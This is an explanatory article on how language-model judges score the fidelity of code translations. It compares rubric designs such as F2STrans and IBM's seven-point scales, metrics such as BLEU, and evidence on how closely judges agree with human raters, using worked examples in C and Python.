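# Grading code translations from 1 to 5 with a language model: how it works and how reliable the scores are

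## What does it mean to grade a code translation, and why ask a language model?

Code translation means rewriting a program, called the *source program*, in another programming language so that the new program does the same thing. Someone has to judge how faithful the translation is before anyone relies on it. Researchers and companies have begun to use language models for this. The model reads both programs and returns a grade, for instance from 1 for a translation that fails to 5 for one that fully reproduces the source program.

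Much of the demand for code translation comes from old business software. COBOL, a language from 1959, still runs core systems at large banks, insurers and government agencies. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026) repeats an IBM figure that COBOL supports more than 40% of online banking systems. Programmers who know the language are hard to find, so these institutions spend heavily on multi-year programmes to move the code to languages such as Java, according to Vals AI's benchmark *Code Migration* (2026). People who move C programs to Rust mostly do it for security, because C permits memory errors that attackers can exploit and the Rust compiler rejects most programs that contain them.

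### Behaviour, logic and structure

*Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* (Hans, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical example, a short block of COBOL that adds a customer to a database. If a flag is on, the program supplies the customer number; otherwise the database assigns one. After each attempt to add a customer, the program checks a status code, and if it isn't zero, the program sets a return code of 90, writes an error message and stops. Java reports a failed database call by throwing an exception, so the translation moves the error handling into a separate "catch" block.

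The translation is faithful in behaviour if it gives the same output as the original for every valid input, a property called *functional equivalence*. It is faithful in logic if it reaches that output by the same calculations and decisions. It is only partly faithful in structure, because its statements are arranged differently.

The three can differ much more than this. For example, a C program might use a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to n. One Java translation has nearly perfect structure, with the same loop, variable names and layout, but its behaviour is wrong because the loop stops one step early, so for n = 10 it returns 45 instead of 55. Another translation replaces the loop with the formula n × (n + 1) / 2, which correctly returns 55 but uses different logic.

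People also want different things from a translation. When Kling (2026) moved the JavaScript parser and compiler of the Ladybird web browser from C++ to Rust, the new code had to produce byte-for-byte the same output as the old, and about 65,000 tests found no regressions. In *Translating All C to Rust*, the American defence research agency DARPA asks for Rust of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would write, which can mean departing from the structure of the C. Identical behaviour alone is not enough either. A submission that merely wraps the original executable would behave identically without translating any code, so Vals AI gives it a score of zero. *Fidelity*, as a judge grades it, is how closely a translation keeps the source program's behaviour, logic and structure. A single score has to cover all three, even though a translation can keep one more closely than another.

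### Running the translation

The most direct way to check a translated program's behaviour is an execution-based test, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Researchers often summarise the results as *computational accuracy*, which *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of translated programs that run without errors and give the same outputs as the source program on the tests.

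This needs test cases and a working environment, and old software often has neither. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026) describes a European energy operator's reservoir simulator, 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 with no test suite or central documentation. Mistral built a harness to check that the old and new programs agreed numerically. People checking a translation of a COBOL program may not have access to the databases and file systems that the program uses.

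Hans and colleagues, at IBM, got round both problems by generating the tests. Their tool follows each path through a block of COBOL and records the conditions an input must meet to take it. A constraint solver then finds values that meet those conditions. The tool runs the COBOL on these values, records the outputs, and writes Java tests that expect the same outputs. It replaces database calls with prepared answers, a technique known as mocking. In one set of 33 programs, the tests covered every branch in 43 of the 51 blocks that had more than one path. More recently, Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, used an AI agent to search for inputs and reached 91.9% of the branches in a production-like COBOL program.

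Covering every branch is still a long way from covering every input. The translation that computes n × (n + 1) / 2 has no branches at all, so one test with n = 10 covers it completely, and it passes. But if both programs store their numbers as 32-bit integers, the product becomes too large at n = 46,341 and the Java program returns a negative number, while the loop in the source program still gives the right sum. Hans and colleagues say plainly that their tests cannot guarantee equivalence: a failed test exposes a problem, and a passed one raises confidence. (The tests can be wrong too, and fail a sound translation.)

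### Comparing the text

Reference-based metrics take less work than running the code. They compare the translation with a reference translation, usually one that a person wrote in the target language, and score the overlap. BLEU, which was developed for translations between human languages, counts the short runs of tokens (the smallest units of code, such as names and brackets) that the two texts share. The usual version, BLEU-4, looks at runs of one to four tokens. CodeBLEU also compares the syntax trees and how data flows between variables. ChrF++ mainly compares runs of characters.

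Small choices in how the code is prepared can change these scores. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation* (2023) reports that "Array.sort()" could be counted as one token instead of five, which made the BLEU scores wrong until the researchers put spaces between tokens.

The larger problem is that overlap is a poor measure of behaviour, as researchers have known for years. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) pointed out that two programs that differ by a few characters get a high BLEU score even though they may compute different things, while two equivalent programs with different implementations get a low one. The metrics stayed popular anyway. *A Systematic Literature Review on Neural Code Translation* (2025) counted 24 studies that used BLEU and 18 that used CodeBLEU, compared with 17 that used computational accuracy. Some newer work, such as *Enhancing LLM-Based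 Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026), uses tests as the main measure and CodeBLEU as a supplementary measure of structure.

Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, found that the overlap is a poor measure of whether a translation is correct. They used a tool called Csmith to generate 1,024 random C programs, each of which computes a checksum over its intermediate values as it runs. They compiled every program into machine code twice, once without optimisation and once with heavy optimisation. A 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLM Compiler then translated the machine code back into LLVM code, a higher-level language that compilers use internally. The researchers compiled and ran each translation, and counted it as correct if its checksum matched the original program's. The model translated 33% of the unoptimised programs correctly and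 63% of the optimised ones.

For every translation that compiled, the study also measured the textual similarity between the original machine code, in its readable form, and the machine code from the round trip, then correlated that similarity with correctness. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect link, and 0 would mean none.

| Metric | Correlation with correctness, unoptimised (566 programs) | Correlation with correctness, optimised (919 programs) |
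|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| CodeBLEU | −0.05 | 0.35 |

Among the unoptimised programs, the faulty translations had a slightly higher average CodeBLEU score (0.85) than the correct ones (0.84). The highest correlation, 0.35 for CodeBLEU on optimised code, is weak but not zero, so "negligible", the word used in the paper's abstract, is a little too strong. The study also tested only one model, on decompiling random programs, and left out translations that failed to compile, some of which a similarity metric might have caught. The exact correlations therefore may not carry over to other kinds of translation, but BLEU is still a poor test of whether a COBOL program works after translation to Java.

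### Proof and human review

No procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Suppose one could. Take any program P and build a second program that runs P, discards its output, and then prints 0. This second program is equivalent to one that only prints 0 exactly when P eventually stops, so the procedure could be used to determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. It is still possible to prove that particular programs are equivalent, and people do write such proofs.

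The remaining option is human review. An experienced developer can read both programs, notice a changed rounding rule, and judge whether the new code is good. But the work is slow, reviewers get tired, and Hans and colleagues note that few developers know both COBOL and Java. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it requires.

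### The language model as judge

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to assess a piece of work. He et al. define it as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to be judged, and optionally a reference. It returns a result and, if the user wants them, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The judge discussed here does pointwise evaluation, which means it grades one translation by itself. In a pairwise evaluation, it would choose the better of two. The criterion is fidelity, and the prompt includes a rubric that defines each score. The item is the translation together with its source program. There is usually no reference.

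A language model can judge a translation without test cases, a running database or a reference translation, because the source program already defines what the translation should do. In principle, it can recognise that a loop and a formula compute the same sum, even though BLEU would score them as dissimilar because they share few tokens. It can also assess qualities that tests don't measure, such as readability, and give reasons that a developer can check against the code. IBM already uses such a judge on COBOL. *Enterprise Scale COBOL to Java Translation* reports separate scores from an automated judge, with a median above 80% for structure and above 75% for function, where a single fidelity grade would combine the two.

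A language model judge reads the code without running it, so its verdict on what the program does is a prediction that may be wrong, however confident the explanation sounds. There is also little direct evidence on translation. Of the 42 studies that He and colleagues collected up to August 2025, 27 had language models judge newly generated code and two had them judge translated code.

### Measures of agreement and error

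Researchers check a judge's scores by comparing them with human scores or test results. They use several measures, and the same judge can look much better on one than on another.

*Correlation* is how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation takes each score's distance from its own rater's average and reports how closely the two sets of distances line up on a straight line, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 to 1. Spearman's correlation does the same with ranks in place of scores, so only the order counts. Kendall's goes through all pairs of translations, takes the number that both raters put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. (On a five-point scale many translations tie, and a common variant corrects for that.)

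*Absolute agreement* is how far two raters give the same numbers. The usual measure is the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC. In its absolute-agreement form it is

ICC = variance between translations / (variance between translations + variance between raters + leftover variance)

The middle term in the denominator grows when one rater systematically gives higher scores than the other. The consistency form of the ICC leaves that term out, so an ICC means little unless the reader knows which form it is.

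Suppose human reviewers give four translations the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4. Judge A gives 2, 3, 4 and 5. Judge B gives 2, 1, 3 and 4.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Identical scores | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Judge A correlates perfectly with the humans but never gives the same score as they do. A is the better judge for ranking translations from worst to best, but B is better if a 4 needs to mean what the humans meant by a 4. In the column for B, the same single swap lowers Kendall's measure more than Spearman's, so a Kendall figure from one study can't be compared directly with a Spearman figure from another.

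Scores are often used to make decisions, and then errors matter more than correlation. Suppose a team accepts every translation that scores 4 or more. Judge A gave the third translation a 4, so the team would accept it. If the humans were right that it deserved a 3 and was faulty, this would be a *false acceptance*, in which a faulty translation is judged sound. The opposite error, a *false rejection*, sends back a sound translation.

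Overall accuracy can hide the difference between false acceptances and false rejections. For example, a judge might grade 100 translations, 10 of them faulty, and accept 5 of the faulty ones and reject 9 of the 90 sound ones. It would be right 86 times out of 100 but miss half the faults. Its false acceptance rate would be 50% as a share of the faulty translations, which is the usual measure, but about 6% as a share of the 86 translations it accepted. In a bank's migration, those five faulty programs may go into production, while the nine false rejections take up some hours of a developer's time.

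## What does a 1-to-5 fidelity prompt ask the model to do?

*Function-to-Style Guidance of LLMs for Code Translation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a prompt for grading a translation from 1 to 5 with a language model. The researchers, at Harbin Institute of Technology and Huawei, were training small language models to translate between C, C++, Go, Java and Python with a method they call F2STrans.

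The prompt is a template with four blanks, for the two language names, the source program and the translated program. It opens with an instruction to score the translation, then describes the five levels and shows the two programs. It includes no test results, expected outputs or reference answer, and no request for reasons. Its last line is "### Score:", and the model writes the number immediately after it.

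Most of the levels touch on two things, whether the translation works and how closely it resembles the source program:

| Score | Does it work? | How close is it to the source program? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "would likely not work as intended" | significant differences in logic, structure or implementation |
| 2 | it works | noticeable differences in logic, style or structure |
| 3 | the differences "do not impact overall functionality" | mostly similar, with minor differences or optimisations |
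| 4 | the deviations are "non-critical" | very close, with minor deviations in style or structure |
| 5 | it "works as intended" | highly consistent in logic and structure |

### How the researchers used the scores

Zhang and colleagues used the prompt to choose training data from Codeforces, a website where people submit solutions to programming problems in many languages. These solutions aren't translations, although the prompt calls the second program "translated code". But a C++ solution and a Python solution to the same problem can serve as a training example, as if one were a translation of the other.

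The trouble is that most problems have several solutions. Dijkstra's algorithm and the Floyd–Warshall algorithm both find the shortest path through a network, for example, but where two paths are equally short they may return different ones. A model trained on such a pair would learn to swap one algorithm for another. The researchers therefore wanted pairs that solve the problem in the same way, and they looked for them in three steps:

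1. An embedding model, which turns each program into a list of numbers so that similar programs get similar lists, picked the ten most similar pairs.
2. The judge, a small open model called Qwen 7B, scored those pairs with the 1-to-5 prompt.
3. The researchers ran both programs of the best pairs on the same inputs, and kept a pair only if the outputs were identical.

This partly explains why four of the rubric's five levels describe degrees of resemblance among programs that work. People had written most of these programs to solve the problem, and most of them presumably did. The third step would catch differences in behaviour, so the judge only had to sort pairs by resemblance.

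The researchers also didn't take the number that the model would have written. They read off the probability that the model gave to each of the five numbers, rescaled these so that they added up to 1, and calculated a weighted average:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

If the probabilities for 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, the score is their weighted average, 3.70. A judge that output only the most likely number would give 4. Many of the ten pairs would tie if they were scored in whole numbers, but the averages put them in order.

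To find out whether the judge helped, Zhang and colleagues trained their translation models again with parts of the selection removed, and compared the models' computational accuracy. They used an older benchmark, CodeNet, and a harder one of their own:

| Selection of training pairs | Qwen 0.5B, CodeNet | Qwen 0.5B, new benchmark | StarCoder 3B, CodeNet | StarCoder 3B, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
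| All three steps | 78.9% | 62.1% | 86.7% | 72.9% |
| Without the judge | 77.5% | 59.5% | 84.3% | 70.2% |
| Without running the programs | 78.2% | 60.2% | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| Pairs chosen at random, without regard to similarity | 75.5% | 57.5% | 83.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the judge lowered the results by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points, slightly more than removing the execution step did. Five labels worked better than two, but using more than five made the results worse. Having the judge write its score as a plain number worked less well than using the weighted average, but better than using a two-label judge.

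So the scores were useful for picking training data, but that is only indirect evidence of their accuracy. The researchers didn't compare the judge's scores with human ratings or report what share of the pairs at each score later passed the execution step, though they had the data for the second comparison. The study therefore doesn't show whether a translation that Qwen 7B scores at 4 matches the rubric's description of a 4.

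### Two questions, one number

The rubric uses a single scale to grade both whether a translation works, which is a yes-or-no question, and how closely it resembles the source program, which is a matter of degree. This causes problems when grading real translations, because some of them are broken.

Level 1 is the only level for code that would probably fail, but it also requires significant differences from the source program. The descriptions of the other four levels imply that the code works. A translation that follows the source program almost line for line but has one small bug therefore doesn't fit any level. It is too similar to the source for a 1, and because it doesn't work, it can't get a 5 or, arguably, a 2, 3 or 4.

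That kind of translation is common. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models asked to translate code often copy statements from the source program with subtle changes for the new language. If one of those changes is wrong, the result is a near-copy with a bug.

Correct translations that use a different method are also hard to grade. A program that replaces a loop adding the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n × (n + 1) / 2 could get a 3, because the formula is an optimisation that doesn't affect the result, or a 2, because the logic is noticeably different. Either way, it scores below a line-by-line copy. That is reasonable if a team wants its developers to recognise the old program in the new one, but not if it wants the code a skilled Rust developer would write, as DARPA does.

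The steps of the scale also differ in size. Going from 5 to 4 may mean a slightly different arrangement of functions, while going from 2 to 1 means that the program no longer works. Two batches with the same average score can therefore contain different numbers of broken programs. For example, a batch of 100 translations with 60 fives and 40 fours averages 4.6 and has no broken programs, while a batch with 90 fives and 10 ones has the same average but includes ten broken programs.

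### An example with integer division

Here is a short piece of C that halves each integer in an array and adds up the results:

```c
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    total += a[i] / 2;
}
```

Version A is a Python translation that keeps the loop:

```python
total = 0
for i in range(n):
    total += a[i] // 2
```

Version B does the same job in one line:

```python
total = sum(int(x / 2) for x in a)
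```

Version A closely resembles the C code, with the same variable names and loop, but its division gives different results for some negative numbers. C rounds the result of an integer division towards zero, while Python's integer division operator, "//", rounds it down. For −3 divided by 2, which is −1.5, C gives −1 and "//" gives −2. Version B gives −1, as C does, because "x / 2" produces −1.5 and "int" then cuts off the part after the decimal point.

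| Program | −3 halved | 4 halved | Total for [−3, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| C source program | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Version A | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Version B | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Version A gives a wrong total whenever the array contains a negative odd number, and a right one otherwise, so a test with only positive numbers wouldn't reveal the fault. Version B is right for every value that a 32-bit integer can hold. (With 64-bit integers it would go wrong too, from 9,007,199,254,740,995 upwards, because "x / 2" is a floating-point number with limited precision. A judge has to know the size of the integers to get this right, and the C code alone doesn't always settle it.)

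Under the F2STrans rubric, version A clearly gets a 5 if the judge misses the rounding. If the judge detects it, no score fits well. A 1 is the only score for code that doesn't work, but version A's differences in logic and structure are tiny. A 4 is possible if the judge treats the rounding as a minor, non-critical deviation, which depends on what the program is for. Version B works but has no explicit loop, so it gets a 3 or perhaps a 2.

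A team that accepts every translation with a score of 4 or more could easily accept version A and send back version B, and both decisions would be wrong.

The weighted average doesn't help here. If the judge gives version A a probability of 0.5 for a score of 5 and 0.5 for a score of 1, the average is 3.0. Version B, a working program with a different layout, also averages 3.0 if the judge puts all the probability on a score of 3. The average therefore hides the uncertainty about whether version A works.

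### Scales based on repair

*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of scale for IBM's COBOL-to-Java translator. The scale's seven levels depend mostly on how much work a developer would need to do to correct the translation. IBM's researchers developed the levels with the experts who were grading the translator's output by hand.

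| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | no real attempt at a translation |
| 2 | invented classes or methods; beyond repair |
| 3 | partly right, with major errors; major effort to fix |
| 4 | mostly right, with moderate errors; moderate effort |
| 5 | mostly accurate, with minor errors; minimal effort |
| 6 | functionally equivalent, but wordy, unidiomatic or with harmless additions |
| 7 | functionally equivalent, concise and idiomatic |

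Translations that behave like the source program score 6 or higher, and those that need a fix score 5 or lower. A near-copy with a small bug, such as version A, which needs a change to only one line, gets a 5. Version B gets a 6 or a 7, so the correct program now scores higher than the faulty one.

IBM's scale gives no credit for resemblance to the source program, and resemblance can even lower the score by a point. Developers call Java that reads like COBOL "JOBOL", and IBM wants to avoid it. A translation that mirrors the COBOL statement by statement might get a 5 under the F2STrans rubric for its close structure but miss the top score on IBM's scale because it isn't idiomatic Java.

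A repair scale measures how much effort a fault takes to fix, so it can understate the harm the fault does. The rounding fault in version A takes seconds to fix once someone finds it, but in a program that calculates payments, it could do a lot of damage before then.

An example from Froimovich and colleagues shows how differently the same number can be interpreted on two scales. They put three faults into the Java translation of a COBOL paragraph that writes a customer record to a file. One line used an undeclared variable, another caught the wrong type of exception, and a third set the program to dump memory when it stopped, which the COBOL did not do. Their judge, whose underlying model they don't name, gave the translation a 5. It identified the exception fault, missed the other two, and reported a problem that didn't exist.

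Java code with an undeclared variable won't compile, so this program couldn't run. A 5 would have been clearly wrong on the F2STrans rubric. It is defensible on IBM's scale because all three faults are small and a developer could fix them quickly, but the judge missed most of them when it gave that score.

A month later, in August 2025, another IBM paper, *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025), used a seven-point scale with different wording for the same task. A translation that gets a 6 may still contain "minor or subtle issues". A 5 is for a translation with major correctness issues, a 4 is for one whose errors prevent it from compiling or running correctly, and a 3 is for one that is incomplete and has undeclared variables. The customer-record program with its undeclared variable could get a 3 or a 4 under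 this rubric. A reader who sees "5 out of 7" in an IBM report would need to know which of the two rubrics the judge was given.

The same researchers also tried a prompt without level descriptions, telling the model only to score the correctness of the translation from 1 to 7, where 7 is the best. The model then has to decide what a 4 means and how serious a rounding fault is.

Fandina and colleagues used scores for a third purpose, filtering test data, on a scale from 0 to 100 divided into bands. Scores of 90 and above are for translations that are equivalent, concise and idiomatic. From 75 to 89, the code is equivalent but wordy or unidiomatic. From 50 to 74, it is mostly correct, with minor issues that a developer can fix with modest effort. From 25 to 49, it shares some logic with the source but has major errors. Below 25, it is largely incorrect, with 0 for code that is empty, broken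 or unrelated. The judge, Llama 3 405B, picked an exact number within the band. It then graded each pair in the opposite direction, treating the COBOL as a translation of the Java, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The reverse grading is meant to give a low score to a translation that has lost part of the source program, because the original is harder to recover from it.

On a plain reading of these rubrics, and if the judge notices the rounding fault, the two Python versions would score as follows:

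| Rubric | Version A (wrong total) | Version B (right total) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 1 to 5 | no level fits | 2 or 3 |
| Froimovich and colleagues, 1 to 7 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
| Fandina and colleagues, 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 or 7 |
| Fandina and colleagues, 0 to 100 | 50 to 74 | 75 to 100 |

The versions could tie on the August seven-point scale. The rounding fault is a "subtle issue", which allows a 6. The top level requires that the translation make no unnecessary changes, so a strict judge could also give version B a 6 for dropping the loop.

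### One score or several

Wang and colleagues had their judges give two scores from 1 to 5 before an overall score. One is for consistency with the source program, and the other is for readability and idiomatic use of the target language. The overall score doesn't have to be the average of the two. In general, a 5 means the translation is nearly perfect, a 4 means it has minor issues, and a 3 means it has major issues but still makes sense. A translation that gets a 2 or a 1 is practically useless.

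One example is a C program with its own small random number generator. It starts from a fixed seed, 675248, so it prints the same five numbers between 0 and 999,999 on every run. The Python translation stores the seed in a variable but never uses it, and calls Python's built-in generator instead. Its five numbers change from run to run and can go up to 1,000,000. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave the translation 2 for consistency, 3 for readability and 3 overall, close to the human raters' average of 3.25. Its explanation was correct that the translation had lost the purpose of the original, but did not mention the change in range.

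With two scores, a developer can see where the problem lies, which an overall 3 would conceal. But the scores can overlap. The Python is short and easy to read, yet GPT-4o gave it a 3 for readability, partly on the grounds that the built-in function didn't reproduce the original algorithm. That is a matter of consistency, so GPT-4o counted the same fault in both scores.

*SEDCoT* (2026), a study of COBOL translation, found that readability was largely independent of correctness. The researchers grouped translated programs by the share of tests they passed, in steps of 20 percentage points, and compared the groups' readability scores. They had expected more correct programs to be more readable. A high readability score is therefore weak evidence that a program works, and a combined score would obscure how the program did on each.

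Even so, Wang and colleagues' split only partly fixes the problem with the F2STrans rubric. "Consistency with the source" can mean the same behaviour or the same structure, and version B has only one of these. Their readability score measures the quality of the new code in its own language, not its resemblance to the source.

A prompt can also drop one of the questions. *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation* (Bitan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that run many calculations at once, often on graphics processors. Its prompt tells the judge, GPT-5-mini, to concentrate on logic and "Ignore style", and to return a score between 0.0 and 1.0 with a short justification. Under these instructions, version B should not lose points for its layout. The researchers combined this score with compiler and test results to train a model that guides the translation. They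 measured success without the judge, counting only translations that compiled, ran and passed the checks.

### Reasons before or after the score

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the score comes first, the reasons that follow can't change it, though they may still help a developer check the verdict. In IBM's example, the judge's explanation opens with "The score of 5 is given because" and then lists the faults.

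Having the judge write its reasons before the score can change the score. To detect the fault in version A, the judge has to recognise that −3 // 2 is −2 in Python, and it is more likely to do so if it has to work through an input in writing. With the F2STrans prompt, the judge writes no reasoning first, because the researchers read the probabilities right after "### Score:". This takes little compute, which matters when there are thousands of pairs to score.

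G-Eval, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, falls in between. The model first writes a list of evaluation steps, which then becomes part of the prompt. After that it has to begin its answer with the score, and it does this 20 times so that the researchers can average the results. This gives fractional scores without access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal. Wang and colleagues criticise the method for demanding the overall score so early, because that limits what the model can gain from thinking through the steps. (Many newer models reason at length before they answer anything, so the last line of the prompt matters less for them.)

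People can also read the judge's reasons and use them to correct the prompt. The experts at IBM found that their judge reported errors that weren't errors, so the prompt now tells it to ignore the COBOL statement EXIT, which needs no translation, and any TODO comments in the Java. It also asks for a count of "hallucinations", meaning pieces of Java that correspond to nothing in the COBOL. The prompt is slightly inconsistent about what the score covers. It asks the judge to score the correctness of the control flow, and a few sentences later to give the score for the translation as a whole.

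### With or without a model answer

None of the translation prompts above includes a model answer, and the judge doesn't need one because it has the source program. A model answer takes expert time to write, and somebody has to update it when the requirements change. It also shows only one of many correct translations, so a judge might mark down version B just for lacking the loop in the model answer.

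Model answers can also be wrong for the purpose. Wang and colleagues took theirs from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same task in different languages. The programs there do broadly the same job, but their exact behaviour may differ noticeably. Human and model scores correlated strongly in the study, but the human raters saw the model answer while grading and the prompted judges didn't.

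A rubric can be much more specific when a good reference solution and tests are available. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which is about other coding tasks, includes a prompt that has a model write a new 1-to-10 rubric for each problem from the correct solution and its test cases. Each level has to refer to details of that problem. For the halving example, such a rubric could reserve the top scores for programs that return 1 for [−3, 4], which would give the judge a specific case to check. A team that already has such a test could also run it directly.

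### A prompt that keeps behaviour and structure apart

The following sketch is an illustration with untested wording. It tells the model to assess behaviour first, look for a specific input on which the programs differ, and grade structure on a separate scale.

```text
You will see a source program in {source language} and a
translation in {target language}.

PART 1: BEHAVIOUR
Look for a valid input on which the two programs give different
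results. Check rounding, the size of numbers, the first and last
pass of each loop, and what happens after an error. Work through
the most promising input step by step in both programs.
Then write one of these:
  DIFFERENT: give the input and both results.
  NO DIFFERENCE FOUND
  CANNOT TELL: say what information is missing.

PART 2: STRUCTURE
Score from 1 to 5 how closely the translation follows the source
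program's structure. Ignore any fault you reported in part 1.
  5  Same steps in the same arrangement, apart from changes the
     new language requires.
  4  Same steps, with a few of them rearranged.
  3  Same steps, but arranged differently throughout.
  2  A different method for part of the task.
  1  A different method for the whole task.

Do not combine the two answers.
```

A judge that follows these instructions correctly would report that version A behaves differently, citing the input [−3, 4] and the results 1 and 0, and give it a 5 for structure. It would find no difference in version B's behaviour and give it a 3 for structure, because version B still halves each number and adds up the results, but without the explicit loop. The formula n × (n + 1) / 2 would get a 1 for structure, but that low score would no longer affect how its behaviour is judged.

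The prompt allows "cannot tell" as an answer because code is often translated in pieces. If a paragraph of COBOL calls another one that isn't in the prompt, the judge can't determine what the call does, and a forced yes or no would be a guess.

In part 1, "different" is a stronger answer than "no difference found" because it comes with an input on which the programs should differ. A developer who can run both programs can try that input and find out in a minute whether the model is right. "No difference found" means only that the model didn't find such an input, and it may have missed one.

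## How closely do the scores match human raters?

Wang and colleagues published the main direct comparison of LLM judges with human raters on translated code in February 2025. They took 50 programs in C, C++, Java and Python from the CodeTransOcean dataset and collected three translations of each, 150 in all. The translations came from a pool of twelve coding models released between August 2023 and September 2024. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 34 billion parameters, so some translations were presumably much better than others.

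Two people who knew the languages each scored every translation from 1 to 5 for consistency with the source program and for readability, then gave it an overall score. The researchers averaged the two overall scores, had a range of judges grade the same translations, and measured how strongly each judge's scores correlated with that average.

### Large models, small models and formulas

In the simplest method, the researchers prompted a model once and took the score it wrote. They tested this with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2.5, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a coding model with 16 billion parameters. They also tested two more elaborate methods, G-Eval and BatchEval, with GPT-4o, as well as Auto-J and Prometheus 2, two smaller models that other researchers had fine-tuned to grade text.

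Some methods don't have a model write a score. GPTScore uses the probabilities that an older OpenAI model gives to the tokens of the translation and of a reference translation. BERTScore compares the embeddings of the tokens in the translation with those in the reference.

| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two human raters, with each other | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| BatchEval with GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
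| GPT-4o, prompted once | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, prompted once | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, prompted once | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| GPTScore | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| ChrF++, the best reference-based metric | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Auto-J | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

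(The paper multiplies its correlations by 100, so BatchEval's 0.81 appears there as 81.32.)

The judges that used GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V2.5 matched the human raters far more closely than any other method did. The reference-based metrics were at a disadvantage because their references, taken from Rosetta Code, don't always behave exactly like the source program. ChrF++ might have done better with references written for the purpose, but probably not as well as those judges.

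Among the small models, which would make cheaper judges, fine-tuning helped only a little. Prometheus 2 reached 0.39, compared with 0.34 for Mixtral, the model it is based on. Some of the low figures may come from badly formatted answers, because the researchers entered a score of −1 whenever they couldn't find a valid score in a judge's reply. The test didn't include Qwen 7B, the judge in the F2STrans project, which has fewer parameters than any of the small judges tested.

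### Why G-Eval and BatchEval added little

G-Eval averages 20 scores from the same model. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 1.0 so that the scores would vary. For the plain prompt they set it to 0, so the model wrote its most likely answer.

BatchEval puts ten translations into one prompt and has the model score them together. It does this for five rounds, arranging the batches so that each contains a mix of scores. Putting good and bad translations side by side is meant to help the model judge them against the whole scale.

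BatchEval raised the Pearson correlation by 0.02 over the plain prompt, and G-Eval lowered it by 0.02. With 150 translations, chance could easily produce differences that small.

One likely reason is that averaging removes only random variation. If GPT-4o overlooks the different rounding rules of C and Python, it will probably do so in most of the 20 attempts, and the average will be wrong too. G-Eval also requires the overall score first, while with the plain prompt GPT-4o could assess consistency and readability before giving an overall score.

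BatchEval isn't really pointwise scoring either, because a translation's score can depend on the other nine in its batch. For a prompt that grades one translation by itself, plain GPT-4o's 0.79 is the relevant figure.

### How near is "near-human"?

Wang and colleagues call the best result near-human, since 0.81 is not far below the 0.86 between the two raters. But the 0.86 compares one person with another, while the 0.81 compares a judge with the average of two people. An average is easier to match, because some of the raters' individual quirks cancel out. If a third person agreed with each rater as well as the raters agreed with each other, that person's correlation with their average would be

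r / √((1 + r) / 2) = 0.859 / √0.929 = 0.89

BatchEval's 0.81 should therefore be compared with 0.89. Equivalently, its correlation with a single rater would be about 0.78, compared with 0.86 between the two raters.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for natural language, found a correlation of 0.78 between the average score of three judges and the average score of three people. It describes this as at least as high as the agreement among the people, whose scores correlated at 0.71 in pairs. However, averaging reduces the noise in individual scores, so the fairer comparison is with the correlation between the three people's average and that of a second panel of three similar people, which would have been about 0.88.

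The gap is also wider when only the order of the translations counts. BatchEval's Spearman correlation is 0.74, compared with 0.83 between the raters, and its Kendall correlation is 0.60, compared with 0.72. Leaving ties aside, these Kendall correlations mean that the judge and the human average put about 80% of pairs in the same order, while the two raters agree on the order of about 86%.

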